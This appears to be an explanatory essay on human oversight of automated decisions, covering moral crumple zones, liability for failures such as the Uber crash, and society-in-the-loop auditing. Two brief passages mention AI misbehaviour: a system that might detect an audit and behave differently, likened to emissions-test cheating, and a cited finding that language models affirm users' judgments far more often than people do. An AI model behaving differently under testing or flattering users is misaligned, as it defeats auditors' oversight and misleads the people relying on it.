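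Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions. In the second case, they would also ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for that effect. The benefits office might answer that caseworkers spend 12 minutes on each flag, can clear flags themselves, and cleared 9% of them last year. An auditor could check each of these details, which the statement "we keep a human in the loop" leaves out.

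### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Chen, thinks that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. His 2022 study of 41 such policies for government algorithms, which Wilson and colleagues draw on, concludes that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Green argues that the policies then make flawed systems look legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the damage. He would rely mainly on institutions, not individuals, to oversee the algorithms.

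The claim that people are "unable" to oversee AI does not hold in every setting. MASAI's radiologists overruled most of the software's highest-risk warnings, and screening still caught a larger share of cancers than standard double reading did. But the argument about legitimacy can rest on the weaker premise that an agency adopted a system because of an untested safeguard. Suppose a system makes 1,000 wrong flags a year, and the benefits office would never have bought it without the promise of human review. If caseworkers catch 300 of these errors, 700 people still lose payments because of a system the office would otherwise have rejected. Whether claimants are worse off overall depends on how many mistakes the office made before it bought the system.

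When a system fails, people often blame whoever was nearest the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The paper calls the operator a "moral crumple zone" because the blame they take protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they mistakenly thought too much water was flowing. Early headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

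Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It first warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. Uber's software had also disabled the car's built-in safety features, which Elish reports would probably have stopped the car in time. Criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, an Uber employee.

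The driver was partly to blame for looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone. But the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, leaving the driver with nothing to do, and people are bad at staying alert in those conditions. The driver's responsibility doesn't explain why the company wasn't held liable.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. The manufacturer took the blame. Elish notes that investigators had months to find the fault before the accidents became widely known, and that the technicians could detect it only through patients' reports of pain.

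There is still a good case for naming a responsible person. Rahwan argues that someone who will bear the consequences of a system's mistakes has a reason to reduce those mistakes. Elish agrees that holding people accountable is reasonable, since society can't hold a machine accountable in the same way. For instance, when a lawyer files citations that a chatbot invented, a law society can discipline only the lawyer.

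The incentive works only if the person can do something about the mistakes. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The paper's standard for moral responsibility requires both a causal link and enough understanding of the situation. By that standard, a caseworker with one minute per flag is a poor candidate for blame, and threatening them with punishment won't give them more time.

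Injured people also need compensation, and courts can award it without identifying a single culprit. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease, so the courts divided liability in proportion to the exposure at each employer. Courts could similarly divide liability among an AI system's developer, the organization that uses it and the person who reviews it. However, it is unclear how they would calculate each share, because there is no obvious measure comparable to asbestos exposure.

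Each party's contribution gets harder to measure as people become more involved. If a caseworker accepts or rejects one recommendation, their contribution is clear. If the caseworker and the system exchange 20 questions and answers, the caseworker may have more control and understand the result better, but it is difficult to tell which exchange caused a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable.

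Liability rules can also influence how organizations design these jobs. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) finds that law already regularly affects whether people stay in the loop. If only the reviewer were liable, a company would have a reason to employ one even if the reviewer caught no errors.

### People outside the loop

The claimant whose payments stop has none of the eight roles. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticizes oversight research for usually focusing on the professional who uses the system instead of the people affected. US legislation is inconsistent about what those people can expect. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* asks whether a human in the loop must be available by default or only on request, and whether that person makes the original decision or only hears appeals.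 If claimants have to request a human, they first need to know that a machine was involved.

Rahwan proposes "society-in-the-loop", which he defines as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. A pilot who monitors an autopilot serves a goal that everyone aboard shares. When a system has broader effects, society must also decide how to trade off values such as privacy and security, and who should gain and who should lose. At the benefits office, somebody has to decide how many honest claimants may lose a payment for each fraud the system catches. A caseworker can correct individual flags but has no authority to set that ratio for everyone.

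Rahwan suggests ways to find out what people want and whether systems comply with those wishes. By 2017, he and his colleagues had collected more than 30 million decisions through a public survey about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Auditors could test a hiring system for discrimination by sending it sample job applications. They would also have to monitor the system in real use, because it might detect a test and behave differently, as some cars' software did during emissions tests.

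Collecting opinions isn't the same as reaching an agreement. A majority might accept a rule that puts most of the risk on a small group, much as a majority vote among raters discards the minority's view. Rahwan sees merit in the journalist Walter Lippmann's objection that ordinary people can't be well informed about every policy question, but replies that experts can't dictate a society's values by themselves.

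*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) focuses on people closer to the system. It argues that good oversight depends on the relationships that professionals using the system have with one another, with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. On this view, professionals develop expertise by working with others. For example, a caseworker may learn which of the system's flags to doubt by discussing odd cases with colleagues, and can help developers by correcting the data behind those flags.

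Banks expects AI to weaken some of these relationships. A precise-looking score can make a colleague's opinion seem unnecessary, and people may come to prefer a more agreeable adviser. In a study that Banks cites, leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did. It is only indirect evidence about oversight, because it doesn't show that officials consult each other less. Less consultation isn't always harmful. Screening in the MASAI trial went without most second readings and still found more cancers, though radiologists could take difficult cases to a meeting.

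An organization can also put someone "over the loop", which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. One person can cover many decisions this way but will notice harm to individuals late. The paper recommends adding live monitoring, and individual approval where the stakes are high or the people affected are vulnerable. Claimants can also help catch mistakes sooner. Someone who loses a payment because of a namesake's income may know about the mistake on the day the money fails to arrive. If they can reach a person with the power to correct it, the office can learn of the mistake before its next review.
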